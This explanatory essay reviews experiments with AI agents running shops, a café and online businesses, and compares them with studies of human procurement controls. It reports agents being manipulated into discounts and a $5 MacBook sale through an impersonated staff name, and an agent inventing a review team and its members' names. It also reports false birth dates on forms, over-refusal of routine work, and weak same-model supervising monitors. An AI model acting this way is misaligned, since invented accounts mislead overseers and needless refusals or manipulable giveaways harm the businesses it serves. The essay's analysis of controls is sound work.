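In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had an agent run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first phase lasted about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, while Andon Labs restocked the shelves and posed as the wholesaler.

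Claudius could give discounts without asking anyone, and customers soon talked it into many. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When one of them questioned this, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without researching what they cost. Anthropic reports that the shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

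In a larger company, someone other than the salesperson would often have to approve a sale below cost. Claudius had no such check. Its customers, Anthropic's employees, were also trying to make it misbehave, so its losses are weak evidence of how often an agent would make such mistakes with ordinary buyers.

### A supervising agent on the same model

The second phase used newer models and changed several controls at once. According to the follow-up report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), the inventory system now always showed Claudius what each item had cost. Claudius could ask customers to pay before it ordered their goods. It still could not make payments itself, so it had to check with a person before every purchase.

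Anthropic also made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery times grew longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, though it's impossible to tell how much each change contributed, and customers had also begun to tire of asking for deals.

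The supervising agent was less successful. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager called Seymour Cash, whose rules required it to approve all financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Refunding a $3 drink gives up the full $3, while a 20% discount gives up 60 cents. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money despite Seymour Cash's management.

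A second agent reviewed the first, but both ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract that fixed the price of onions for delivery in January, both agents were ready to sign, even though a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The review added no protection in this case, and the agents learned of the law from another employee.

Suppose an agent places 10 wrong orders. A reviewer that catches 90% of every kind of error misses one of them on average. If five of the errors come from a gap in knowledge that the reviewer shares, it misses all five and 10% of the rest, or 5.5 on average. A reviewer built on a different model might catch more, and so might a simple rule against selling below cost.

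Claudius worked better with a third agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered custom clothing. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division of work between them. With separate jobs, neither agent depended on the other to catch its mistakes.

### What the human purchasing step stopped

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven agent-run vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts their total sales at more than $14,000. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff often intervened.

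A weakness in the Slack connection let customers copy an Andon Labs employee's name, which they used to persuade an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person still had to make the final purchase. Human review also stopped an agent from emailing MIT about licensing language algorithms at the request of a customer with an imaginary $1 million budget.

The purchasing step gave less protection against what the agents promised. One agent ran a "Happy Hour" at which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold $50 of store credit for $1, and one customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent later calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,345 for $40 in revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled orders.

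Nobody had to buy a Cybertruck, so most of this loss was never realized. Store credit can cause a real loss without any purchase from a supplier, because customers can spend it on goods already in the machine. A company that requires approval for its agent's purchases should therefore also limit the discounts, credits and refunds the agent can give.

*The Wall Street Journal* had a similar machine in its newsroom. Reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

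Andon Labs used two kinds of automated review. One set of models read short stretches of the agents' messages and reported clear misbehaviour as it happened. These models often couldn't tell whether an agent's statement was true, because they saw too little of what came before. Another model periodically read much longer records to look for problems that developed slowly. Andon Labs doesn't give a catch rate for either kind, so it's unclear which found more.

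The agents also described checks that did not exist. When asked who made sure prices were fair, one said that at least two members of a four-person team reviewed every change. When asked for their names, it made up four. Another claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon cart and then waited for a person to click. To establish that duties are separate, a company has to check what each account can do rather than ask the agent.

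Human approval also caused problems when nobody was available. Staff handled refunds by hand, and once took more than half an hour to respond while customers waited. The supervising agent filled its notes with messages about a "nuclear" payment crisis and created pointless tasks. An agent that has to wait needs instructions for what to do in the meantime, such as working on something else.

### A shop and a café

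Andon Labs then moved to larger businesses. SFist (2026) reported that it gave an agent named Luna a company credit card and told it to turn a profit at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, while spending less than $100,000. In these businesses, a lead agent generally directs other agents responsible for procurement, customers and logistics, according to Fortune (2026).

It isn't clear how much Luna decided alone. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's voice 13 days after the shop opened, claims that Luna approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards without prior human approval. Slashdot relates that an SFGate reporter who visited about five months after the launch found that people still had to "rubber stamp" Luna's decisions. The two accounts may describe different periods or different kinds of decision. Luna's own account is the weaker evidence,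 but human review adds little protection anyway if the reviewer approves everything.

By September, the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. Sales were far below the cost of running the model. Much of the loss occurred because few people wanted to buy from the shop, and checking individual payments would not have fixed that.

The Stockholm café gives better evidence about purchasing. Its agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), citing Associated Press figures in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona spent more than $16,000 and took in $5,700 in sales in about the first month. Setup costs account for part of the difference, but Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of staff.

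Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on two other orders. Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. It then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but staff warned that they would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

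In an ordinary purchasing chain, the kitchen staff would have written the request, and they would not have asked for 120 eggs without a stove to cook them on. At the café, the people who knew what was needed saw the order only when it arrived. An Andon Labs staff member blamed some of the mistakes on the model's limited memory, since it forgot old orders once they dropped out of the text it could process at one time. A purchasing system that displayed current stock and recent orders before each purchase would help with the gloves, but the egg order needed a barista to see it before it was placed.

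The AI-run café in Stockholm was still losing money in November. It made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café's revenue (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

### Fifteen businesses with $1,000 each

In a test that began on 30 November 2026, Andon Labs gave three of the newest models five online businesses each. Every business had $1,000, a US bank account and a debit card. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, about 18% of their starting capital, not counting the cost of running the models.

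| Model | Average loss per business | Sales across five businesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 |

GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least money because it did less than the other agents, and it sold nothing. A company that compared the agents only by their losses would still choose it. It spent $65 per business on advertising, filed 21 requests for human help, refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and turned away customers it could have served. Gemini 4 Neon needed less help, but twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms.

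Claude Fable 5.2 lost money mainly through heavy advertising. Each advert was an authorized purchase from a real seller and brought in visitors, but only 1.7% of clicks led to a sale, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Audit has a clear advantage over approval here, because a manager couldn't have known that rate until some money had been spent. A manager who checked the results of the first $50 could have stopped the next $50.

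The test was short and small, and it didn't compare different controls. But the agent couldn't lose more than the $1,000 in each account.

The agents in all these experiments had different powers, which affect how to read their losses.

| Business | What the agent could do alone | What still went to a person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Choose stock, set prices, give discounts | Restocking and other physical work | Lost money |
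| Project Vend, second phase | Set prices; discounts later went to a supervising agent | Every purchase | Few weeks with a loss by the end |
| Andon Market | Order stock without approval, by its own account | Every decision, according to SFGate | $40,000 of $100,000 gone by September |
| Stockholm café | Order supplies | Preparing and serving the food | More than $16,000 spent and $5,700 in sales in about a month |
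| Fifteen online businesses | Buy adverts and run the business | Some tasks that agents passed on | $2,742 lost of $15,000 |

### What companies let agents do

Companies that sell purchasing and banking agents describe a narrower role for them. Qonto, a European business bank with more than 600,000 customers, uses agents to prepare payroll transfers and draft invoices. According to a customer story published by Anthropic, whose model does the agents' most complex work, bank transfers are twice as fast as before. The agent finds the payee and fills in the amount and reference, and the customer approves the transfer before the money moves.

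This division keeps the approval and removes much of the typing. But approvers who don't type the account number themselves may not know where it came from. They have to notice if it is wrong on a completed form, and they may stop looking after a hundred correct ones. The figure for speed doesn't measure how many wrong transfers get through.

Meow's *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* says that an agent can request a payment but that no money moves without approval. The customer can set transfer limits and assign separate roles for initiating and approving payments. The page also offers card spending within limits. If a customer turns this on, purchases within the limit may not need individual approval, so a company should check whether each card payment also triggers an approval request.

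Automation has gone further in supplier negotiation, without a person involved at each step. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot in which a chatbot negotiated with 89 suppliers, reached agreement with 64% of them and saved 1.5% on average. Walmart managers co-wrote the article, and the figures are the company's own. The chatbot worked within terms that Walmart had set beforehand, which is a form of standing approval. The approval was narrow because the company already knew the suppliers and what it was buying.

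Agents can also review what employees spend. At Andon Market, the AI agent Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed and carried out the decision. SFGate adds that the worker had charged snacks to the store's credit card. An agent can compare every card charge with the company's rules at little cost and leave a person to decide whether a doubtful $6 charge was theft or a misunderstanding, since a wrong accusation is harder to reverse than the charge.

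### More authority for buyers in Pakistan

Unlike these experiments, a study of human buyers randomly assigned some to approval in advance and others to more freedom. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. The officers bought everyday supplies for public offices, such as paper and cleaning products. The accountant general's office had to check and approve the paperwork before a supplier could be paid.

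The researchers divided the officers into four groups. One received more autonomy, one could earn a bonus for good value, one received both, and one continued as before. Officers with more autonomy had a cash balance they could spend without the accountant general's prior approval. For their other purchases, the accountant general's office could demand only the documents on a fixed list. The study compared prices for goods with similar features, so that buying a cheaper but worse pen wouldn't count as a saving.

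Autonomy alone reduced prices by 9% without reducing quality. The effect was stronger where the accountant general's office tended to hold approvals until the end of the financial year. The bonus had little effect overall, but it worked where the office did not cause such delays.

Both results depend on who was causing the waste. Taking some power away from the approving office helped where that office was the main obstacle. A bonus couldn't do much there because the officer didn't control the delay. The officer's own effort mattered more where the office approved payments promptly. A supplier who expects to wait months for payment also has good reason to charge more, so slow approval would raise costs even if the office approved every payment.

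On a $500 order, 9% is $45, whereas the earlier example put the cost of delay at $1 per payment. If delay costs $45 and the other figures stay the same, approval by a reviewer who catches 90% of errors is better than a 10% audit only when a wrong payment loses more than about $5,650, over ten times the price of the order. The 9% is an average for one government with a slow approving office, so it shows how much a bad approval system can cost but is not an estimate for a company that answers within the hour.

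The Punjab experiment relaxed a check before spending, and its finding is compatible with Olken's in Indonesia, where the certainty of an audit afterwards reduced missing money. Together, the results support giving buyers more freedom in advance and a real prospect of audit afterwards, at least for officials buying ordinary goods.

### From officials to agents

The lesson about delay applies most directly to AI agents. An agent's suppliers still want to be paid, and the person who approves the payment may still be slow. The $1 limit on US government cards delayed cheap laboratory supplies in much the same way. When software approves payments in milliseconds, a company gains almost nothing by removing the check.

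The bonus doesn't work for an AI agent, which has no salary to raise. Fear of punishment, such as Becker's fines, doesn't work either, so a company that reduces advance approval needs a fixed spending limit to prevent some of the misspending that these incentives would deter in employees.

Agents also lack the official's most familiar motive for overpaying, a share of the money. But Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful made its agents in Project Vend too generous to whoever was asking. A supplier might get a higher price from such an agent just by pressing for it, without a bribe. An auditor would then find no hidden payments, and should compare prices instead.

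The largest difference between officials and AI agents is that 600 officials make different mistakes, while 600 copies of one agent can all make the same mistake at once. After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic similarly warned that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons. Suppose each of 600 officials has a 1% chance of wasting $500 in any week. About six of them will do so, and the government will lose around $3,000 that week. If 600 copies of an agent instead have a 1% chance each week of developing a shared fault that wastes $500 in every office, the average weekly loss is still $3,000, but the government loses nothing in most weeks and $300,000 in about one week in a hundred.

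Dishonest sellers also gain from this. They have to try a trick again on each new official, but the false Slack name that got MacBooks for $5 could have worked on every copy of the agent with the same connection. Limits for each office don't help much against this, which is another reason to set one total limit for the whole organisation.

But the shared fault is easier to find. An auditor who checks six of the 600 offices would see it in all six, but would usually miss the six careless officials. If the government installs each new version of the agent in six offices first and audits them for a week before installing it in the rest, a fault that shows up at once costs $3,000 instead of $300,000.
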